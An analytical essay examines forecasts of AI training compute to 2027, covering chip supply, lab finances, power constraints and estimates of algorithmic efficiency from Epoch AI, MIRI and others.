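One estimate of training compute starts from OpenAI's budget. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to research and development, as in 2025, and a tenth of that half went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs would cost $2.5 billion. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, or $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, $2.5 billion buys 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 3.7 × 10²⁷ with a year's improvement in chips, though several models would share it. A second estimate starts from the capacity of data centers. New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. Running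 all of them for 100 days at 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers would deliver 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 would deliver 4.5 × 10²⁷.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimate from leaked hardware details |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.1–4.9 × 10²⁶ | Calculated from estimated cluster size and run length |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
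| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | Inference, with no reliable figure |
| Largest models of 2026 | 2026 | 1–5 × 10²⁷ | Guess from budgets and buildings |

### Why runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for ever

The size of a training run depends on the world's stock of AI chips, the lab's share of that stock, the share of the lab's chips assigned to the run, and the run's length and utilisation. Only the stock can keep growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year and training runs grow 5 times a year, the other factors together have to double every year. At that rate, a run that uses 1% of the world's AI chips today would need all of them in less than seven years if its length and utilisation stayed the same.

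So far the largest AI developers have had plenty of room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, with perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers, and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

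Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at that date OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figure for DeepMind could be from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because newer chips also do more computation per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in those two years, or about 4 times a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose.

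AI companies can keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total grows for a few years. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to spend 2.7 times as much each year as the year before, even if chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, about 7% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI is dramatically speeding up economic growth by then.

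Aschenbrenner's table has numbers of the same size, including $8 trillion of AI investment in 2030. He thought AI able to do office work would pay for it. His 2027 date doesn't depend on this, since the labs still have room to take a larger share until then. But if automated research hasn't arrived by about 2030, raw compute will probably be growing more slowly, and forecasts of later dates can't be based on the same trend.

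### Money, power, chips and time

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, the same four OOMs that Aschenbrenner projected for the 2030 cluster. On its dashboard, Epoch AI still describes the trends as apparently set to continue through 2030. Its work on the labs' share of chips is more pessimistic about the last years of the decade, and more convincing, because it accounts for who is already using the supply.

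More money has gone into AI than most people in 2024 expected. Aschenbrenner guessed that AI investment worldwide would reach $500 billion in 2026. The largest cloud companies alone were on track for nearly $700 billion of capital spending, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though not all of it buys computing power. He also imagined a single big technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. No company had reached that level by August, but You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning a combined $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

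Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projects that the cloud companies' combined capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The labs also depend on borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind chips and buildings for Anthropic. In the largest deal, investors lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, but investors wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last.

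Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the deals support that for the next year or two. The deals also mean that suppliers are guaranteeing their own sales. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all on compute, against $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* observes that the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. If revenue stalls, lenders would probably pull back well before any physical limit applied.

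Aschenbrenner expected power to be the biggest constraint on supply and proposed natural gas as the quick solution. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts up to May 2026, found his predictions with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Companies can now build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so most of the large sites for 2027 are already under construction. Grid connections remain slow enough that in June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large users, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports. Labs get around the problem partly by using many sites. OpenAI and Anthropic each plan for a total of ten or more gigawatts across their sites, whereas Aschenbrenner projected a single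 10 GW cluster in 2028. He did note that spreading a training run over a hundred places would make the power much easier to find.

He thought chips were a smaller constraint than power, except for two parts: high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins it to the processor. He was right about those parts, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies as the bottlenecks of 2025. Memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. His claim that chips matter less than power is more doubtful. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual rates. Supply is responding, with Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubling between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI sees some signs that overall growth is slowing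 further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation.

The length of a run has a limit that no budget can remove. Suppose a lab wants a model by a certain date and has to settle on its chips and methods when the run starts. A longer run has more time but must start earlier, with worse equipment and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of d years achieves effective compute proportional to

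d × e^(−g × d)

This is greatest when d = 1/g. If the capacity of the largest site grows 3.3 times a year, g is 1.19 and the best run length is about ten months. If methods also improve by Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year, g rises to about 2.35 and the best length falls to five months. The 90 to 165 days estimated for GPT-4.5 is already close to that length. Lengthening the run from GPT-4's 95 days to five months gives a one-time 1.6-fold increase in compute.

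### Budgets and runs to the end of 2027

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, and computing power per gigawatt keeps growing by about a third a year, OpenAI would end 2027 with some 19 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. 22V Research (2026), citing a Broadcom conference call, puts Anthropic's demand at 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within twelve months, nearly twice its annual rate of compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. These are contracts and intentions, and construction often runs late, but even half of OpenAI's planned increase would leave it with more than five times the computing power it had at the end of 2025.

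Final training runs need only a small part of this. Aschenbrenner's projected hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would take 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a single site has had enough chips for that since March 2026. A 100-day run on the whole of Colossus 2 would use more than 200 times GPT-4's compute. The completed Hyperion could reach 500 times, but too late for a model finished in 2027. His projection for raw compute therefore requires no further breakthrough in construction or finance, but a lab would have to commit most of a giant site to one model for three months while customers and its own researchers also want the chips.

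## How algorithmic efficiency is measured

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from results, because outsiders can't observe better training methods the way they can count chips using permits and satellite images. They choose a level of performance and compare the training compute used by the first model to reach it with the smaller amounts later models needed. If a 2024 model matches a 2023 model using a third as much compute, efficiency tripled in a year.

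*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this estimate of algorithmic efficiency to economists' estimates of productivity, which is the growth in output that more labour and machinery can't explain. Both are remainders, so they include any errors made elsewhere in the calculation. If an outsider underestimates a model's training compute, for example, the error looks like an improvement in algorithms.

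### A fixed threshold and a yearly rate

Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of this kind for ImageNet, a collection of photographs for programs to label. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, as their threshold and rebuilt 15 popular models. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

Halving the compute needed is the same as doubling effective compute, so people use "halving time" and "doubling time" interchangeably. A time of T months converts like this:

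yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

OOMs per year = 3.61/T

Sixteen months is therefore 1.7 times a year, or 0.23 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year requires a doubling every 7.2 months.

This measure is sensitive to the choice of threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the rate could vary about tenfold depending on whether the threshold was easy or hard. An old method can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so the new methods seem to save little. To reach a hard threshold, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute, all of which counts as savings from the new methods.

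Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one equation to a large set of ImageNet models. Simplified, its main part is

performance = a + b × (years since 2012) + c × ln(compute)

with a curve on top to keep accuracy between 0 and 100%, and a similar part for the number of training images. Here b is what a year of better methods adds and c is what more compute adds, so a year of progress is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(b/c). They found that effective compute doubled every nine months, or 2.5 times a year. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which is anything from 8 times a year to 1.4.

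An equation like this in effect averages over many thresholds. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that it needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Adding time to the scaling law

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 whose parameters, training tokens and loss on standard collections of text were known. Then they took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues for loss and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective versions that grow over time:

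N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. With a positive g_N, a later model performs as if it had more parameters than it really has, and g_D does the same for text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up, and effective compute doubles every

ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years

They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), or 0.43 OOMs a year (0.25 to 0.80). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a close range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

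Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year is thus close to the central estimate. But the interval for how long efficiency takes to double is too narrow. It widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months when Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled the ten best versions of their model. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with updated data, which puts the efficiency gain at between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

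The estimate is uncertain partly because newer models are usually also bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. It also relies on a long extrapolation. The central rate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023, compared with roughly a million times from raw compute, but the dataset contains no direct example of an efficiency gain even half that large. The estimate covers only pretraining, and it can't separate better text from better use of the same text, though both count towards effective compute.

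The fit also gives an estimate of the gain from the transformer, the design that all the GPT models use. Its introduction in 2017 was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of average progress.

### When some labs are better than others

The formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods in any given year. This is false, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how it can bias the estimate. If the labs with the best methods also train on the most text, the fit attributes gains from the methods to the text and underestimates progress. If labs with weaker methods compensate by training on more text, the fit overestimates progress.

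The correlation between dataset size and quality of methods could be positive or negative. A lab with a large dataset probably has engineers who are good in other respects too, but a lab whose methods are already winning has less reason to pay for a huge run. To see how much this could matter, Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much the labs differ, which he had to assume.

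Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the rate of progress by dividing the effect of time by the effect of scale. Their scaling exponent for training text is about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, put it at about 0.37. If the experiments are right, the estimated logarithmic rate of progress is nine times too high, and efficiency would have improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year rather than 2.7. Anson Ho, the lead author, has called this potentially devastating.

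The factor of nine is probably much too large. The 0.37 comes from a formula with a floor under the loss, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues mostly left out because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Without a floor, loss seems to respond less to scale, so the exponent comes out smaller. Kaplan and colleagues also used no floor and found 0.095 in controlled experiments, about 2.4 times the 0.04 figure. Whitfill called his figure a first pass, and the two results could differ for many other reasons. Still, an error of 2.4 across the whole estimate would cut progress to a factor of about 1.5 a year, less than half of what Aschenbrenner assumed.

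Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the differences between labs directly. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used each model's training compute, release period and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They attributed the remaining variation to the individual models.

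Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the whole dataset, or roughly 3.5 times a year, given the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft was 61 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Even after accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, a gap as large as three years of shared progress.

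Whitfill's premise is right, although some of the 61 probably comes from how compute is counted. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by bigger models, and the total doesn't include the bigger models' compute.

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but this deserves less weight. They put the increase in training compute from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 at nearly 5,000-fold, which implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. The estimate based on GPT-4.5's chips and training time is about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 280 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. With the smaller increase, compute accounts for about a third less of the improvement between the two models in their equation.

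### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single test is useful only for a few years. GPT-2 would score zero on the hardest current benchmarks, and recent models get nearly everything right on the old ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

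score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The software looks for the set of values that best reproduces all the scores at once.

Researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if a third model shares a benchmark with each. For example, a middling model tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark can connect an old model tested only on the easy one to a new model tested only on the hard one. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI publishes an updated version with easier-to-read numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

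On the original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained 0.55 a year. A single number does not show specialisation. Claude models, for example, do better on software tasks than their overall ability predicts, and worse on a test that uses images. Deliberate training for benchmarks seems to be a small problem. Models scored only 0.12 higher on benchmarks whose results the labs advertise than on benchmarks the labs ignore, and the difference was not statistically significant.

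Release dates and training compute play no part in building the scale, so it makes sense to compare ability with them afterwards. Ho, Denain and colleagues used

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at models of different sizes from the same family, trained with the same recipe. Three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's ability. Among the most capable models, better methods added about 0.30 a year. That is worth 0.77 OOMs of compute, or about 6 times a year.

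The estimate depends heavily on those 12 models. Efficiency grows 4 times a year with the k of the Llama 2 family and 20 times with that of Llama 3.1, because Llama 3.1 gained less from extra compute and so more of the progress is attributed to better methods. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. The choice of k has an even larger effect when comparing two particular models. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is equivalent to about 500 times as much effective compute with the average k, 190 times with that of Llama 2 and 6,300 times with that of Llama 3.1.

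The researchers checked the result in three other ways. Estimating k from all models together, whatever their recipe, gives 2.7 to 3.5 times a year, but this attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year. They also looked for later models that reached the same ability with less compute, and got rates from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They trusted this last method least. It can give implausible rates when models are released close together. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would be an efficiency gain of 244 million times a year if it continued at that rate.

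### How fast other developers catch up

The highest estimate relies on this kind of direct comparison. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The author, Aaron Scher, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes as an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, he found the first model to pass it and every later model that passed it with less compute than any before. A line through these models gives the rate of progress for that threshold.

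The rates for single thresholds ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted most came to 57, which he rounded to 60.

The 30,000 figure comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed it and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used far less compute. Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute for what it could do, so the difference does not reflect a week of improvement in training methods.

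One critic thought that this fully explained the result. He argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model drove it, and that their developers were widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for mediocre methods. In response, Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Thresholds first passed by other models still gave rates of 16 to 26. The critic accepted that he had been wrong about this, though he thought the drop in the average was large for removing only two models.

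His other objections still hold. Developers have had more time to train later models for these benchmarks, and many later models reason at length before they answer, which replaces some training compute with compute at the time of use. By the end, the two disagreed less than their argument suggests, and both thought 3 times a year was too low a figure for catching up. For one performance level, Scher expected the compute needed to fall about 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

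Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates aren't purely a product of outliers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with around a tenth of the training compute. That works out to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year. But Alibaba used distillation for its Qwen 3 models, training smaller models on the outputs of a larger one, and this estimate leaves out the larger model's compute.

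Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and used 3% of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them because a developer who is catching up can use whatever models already exist. That is the right choice for his question, which matters a lot to anyone worried about how soon a dangerous ability will take little compute to reproduce.

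A measure of catch-up progress is the wrong choice for Aschenbrenner's projection. Distillation makes it cheaper to copy an ability that some model already has, but it doesn't give the leading lab a better model than the best one it can learn from. Followers also benefit from published methods and from knowing that the ability is achievable. Scher said explicitly that he had measured catch-up, and that progress at the frontier is a different quantity.

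### Prices and the cost of running models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) asked how quickly it gets cheaper to run a model of a given quality. They used the Internet Archive to recover price lists from April 2024 to October 2025, then calculated what it would have cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. Prices per token would have been misleading, because reasoning models may have a low price per token but use an enormous number of tokens.

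The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on a mathematics test. Part of this fall came from cheaper chips and from competition that forced some companies to accept lower profit margins, rather than from better algorithms. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so many companies can offer the same one, and its price should stay close to the cost of running it. After they also divided by the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was a factor of about 3 each year.

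Rates vary widely around the average. Among all models, the price of achieving the highest GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7.

A threefold improvement per year is close to the estimates for pretraining, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the two rates as agreeing. The match is weak support at best, because developers can cut running costs tenfold by training a small model past the compute-optimal point, using roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Running costs can therefore fall quickly without any improvement in training efficiency.

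Tadepalli still has a good reason to consider running costs, because he models a future in which AI systems do the research, and the cost of running a model determines how many artificial researchers a lab can afford. He gives the price estimate half the weight and divides the other half among three training estimates, one of which counts only gains that don't depend on scale and is far lower than the rest. His weighted average is 2.5 times a year. Prices should count for much less in a projection of training compute.

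### Which rate to use for the projection

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | What it measures | Yearly factor | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training of image models | 2.5 (1.4–8) | 0.40 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text | Pretraining | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Training, only gains shared by all developers | about 3.5 | 0.54 |
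| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | Training, most capable models | 6 (1–50) | 0.78 |
| MIRI | Intelligence Index | Training, catching up | 16–60 | 1.2–1.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond and mathematics | Running open-weight models | about 3 | 0.5 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between estimates arises because they measure different things. Loss on text reflects pretraining alone, whereas a benchmark score also benefits from whatever a developer does to the model afterwards, including training it to reason. The combined benchmarks should therefore show faster progress than the loss does, although they measure the gains after pretraining imperfectly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use at that stage. Progress in catching up with earlier models should be faster still.

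Aschenbrenner needs the rate at the frontier, and he counts post-training gains separately. The estimate from loss on text best fits his definition, and it is close to his half an OOM. The higher figure from the combined benchmarks includes some of what he calls unhobbling, so using it for algorithmic efficiency and then adding all the post-training gains would count part of the improvement twice.

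In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year. This is a judgement that he says could change from one day to the next. He mainly argues that several methods with different flaws all give estimates of at least a few-fold a year. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, which used about the same training compute but scores far higher on a broad exam. Together with the scores of other GPT models, this suggests a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year, though only for part of the training.

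Ho has his own doubts about the higher number, 10 times a year. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gain, and that some of the improvements raise efficiency only in large models.

The width of his range, from 2 to 50 times a year, matters more for the projection than its centre. Over four years, the low end multiplies effective compute by 16 and the high end by more than six million. Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year multiplies it by 100 over the same period.

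## Whether efficiency gains can be separated from scale

Multiplying training compute C by an efficiency gain A assumes that A is the same at every scale. A method that halves the compute needed to train a small model must also halve it for a large one. If the gain varies with scale, it is a function of compute, f(C), and part of its growth over the years comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas.

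In a made-up example, an old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. To halve the part of the loss above the floor, the old method needs 100,000 times as much compute and the new one needs 10,000 times as much.

| Loss above the floor | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 2 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 100 |

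A lab that uses the new method at 10¹⁹ FLOP gets a tenfold gain. If it then scales its runs to 10²³ FLOP and changes nothing else, the gain becomes a hundredfold. Its training compute has grown 10,000 times, but its effective compute, the FLOP the old method would need to match its results, has grown 100,000 times. An outsider who attributes the difference to algorithms will report tenfold algorithmic progress over a period in which only the size of the runs changed.

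More generally, if the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−γ), then

f(C) ∝ C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method. In the example the ratio of the exponents is 5/4, so the gain grows as the fourth root of compute. With equal exponents it is constant, and E = A × C works as intended.

Developers don't assume that an efficiency gain stays constant across model sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every pretraining change on a range of model sizes and keeping only the changes that reliably save compute across that range.

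### Taking the modern transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure f(C). It examines what produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023. The November 2026 revision gives smaller totals than the ones most commentary quotes.

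The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a working model with an older one and measure how much more compute the model then needs. The transformer tested had 3.6 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as GPT-2. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from rescaling the numbers inside the model before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A better algorithm for adjusting the parameters gave a gain of 1.67 times, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44 times. Several other changes gave less than 1.2 times each.

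These gains don't multiply. The product of all the separate estimates, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, is 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the old design directly with the modern transformer, the gain was only 7.9. For four refinements made to the transformer since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain 1.33. They suggest that the parts of each design suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern model does more damage than replacing the whole design. Multiplying the separate gains from a lab's inventions will therefore probably overstate their combined effect.

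For innovations the experiments did not test, published estimates suggest further gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts models, 3 times from better datasets and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total gain at this small scale to about 76 times, still almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure.

### The two changes that grow with scale

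The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one token at a time and has to fit everything it retains into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The loss above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Nearly all of the change in exponent therefore came with the switch to the transformer. At these exponents, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

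The other change is the Chinchilla rebalancing, which in 2022 corrected how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gain from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, rather than training models to measure it. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute frontier of 2023, the older recipe of Kaplan and colleagues calls for about 50 billion parameters but only 43 billion tokens. A balanced model reaches the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. The same formula gives a gain of 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 64 times at GPT-4's compute, because the older recipe's shortage of training text gets worse as models grow.

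Extending the LSTM and transformer curves to the 2023 frontier gives a gain of 352 times. Innovations whose value doesn't depend on scale add a factor of 2.6, so the whole reconstruction is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

with small differences due to rounding. Counted in OOMs, the transformer accounts for 72% of this gain, and the transformer and the rebalancing together for 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. (The first version of the paper had 6,930, which Tadepalli still uses in a forecasting model of October 2026.)

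Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that the transformer made training only 7.2 times more compute-efficient, because they assumed its advantage was the same at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the steady yearly progress in the earlier estimate came from this one invention, whose advantage grew as developers bought more chips.

### How well the reconstruction holds up

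The experiments were very small, with final runs taking three days on eight V100 chips. The largest LSTM used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. The ablation results apply to models with a loss of 5.3, which means the models typically gave the right token a probability of 0.5%.

A long extrapolation magnifies any error in the slopes. If the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP is held fixed, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction changes the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, since researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs.

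The value of the rebalancing is probably too high. The calculation uses constants from 2022 that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants reduce the gain at the 2023 frontier from a factor of 3.7 to 2.4, which would lower the total to about 2,200. Developers also didn't always follow the old recipe. Following it with GPT-3's compute would have meant about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. By the corrected formula, GPT-3 used 1.6 times as much compute as a balanced model of equal performance, whereas a model that followed the recipe would have used 5.5 times as much.

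But the paper may also understate how many innovations depend on scale. It treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies in which this gain rises with compute, though their estimates of its size differ widely. The gain reaches 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

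*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view, mainly from published results. It distinguishes compute-dependent advances, which bring most of their benefit in large models, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. By its estimates, two compute-dependent advances, the transformer and mixture-of-experts, multiplied effective compute by 20 to 50 and by 7 to 11 respectively. Two compute-independent refinements, a way of encoding token positions and a form of rescaling, each multiplied it by only about 1.7. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts the compute-dependent share of historical gains at perhaps 99%, though nearly all of that comes from the transformer and its derivatives.

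Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments are less convincing. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent methods made the small model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, and had almost no effect on the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. The gains rose with model size, as expected, but neither method beat the baseline. A package of three compute-independent methods fell from a gain of 3.5 on the small model to 1.8 on the larger one. Every method they tested had a smaller effect on the larger model, whether it was classed as compute-dependent or compute-independent. The experiments used only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so they provide little evidence about frontier models.

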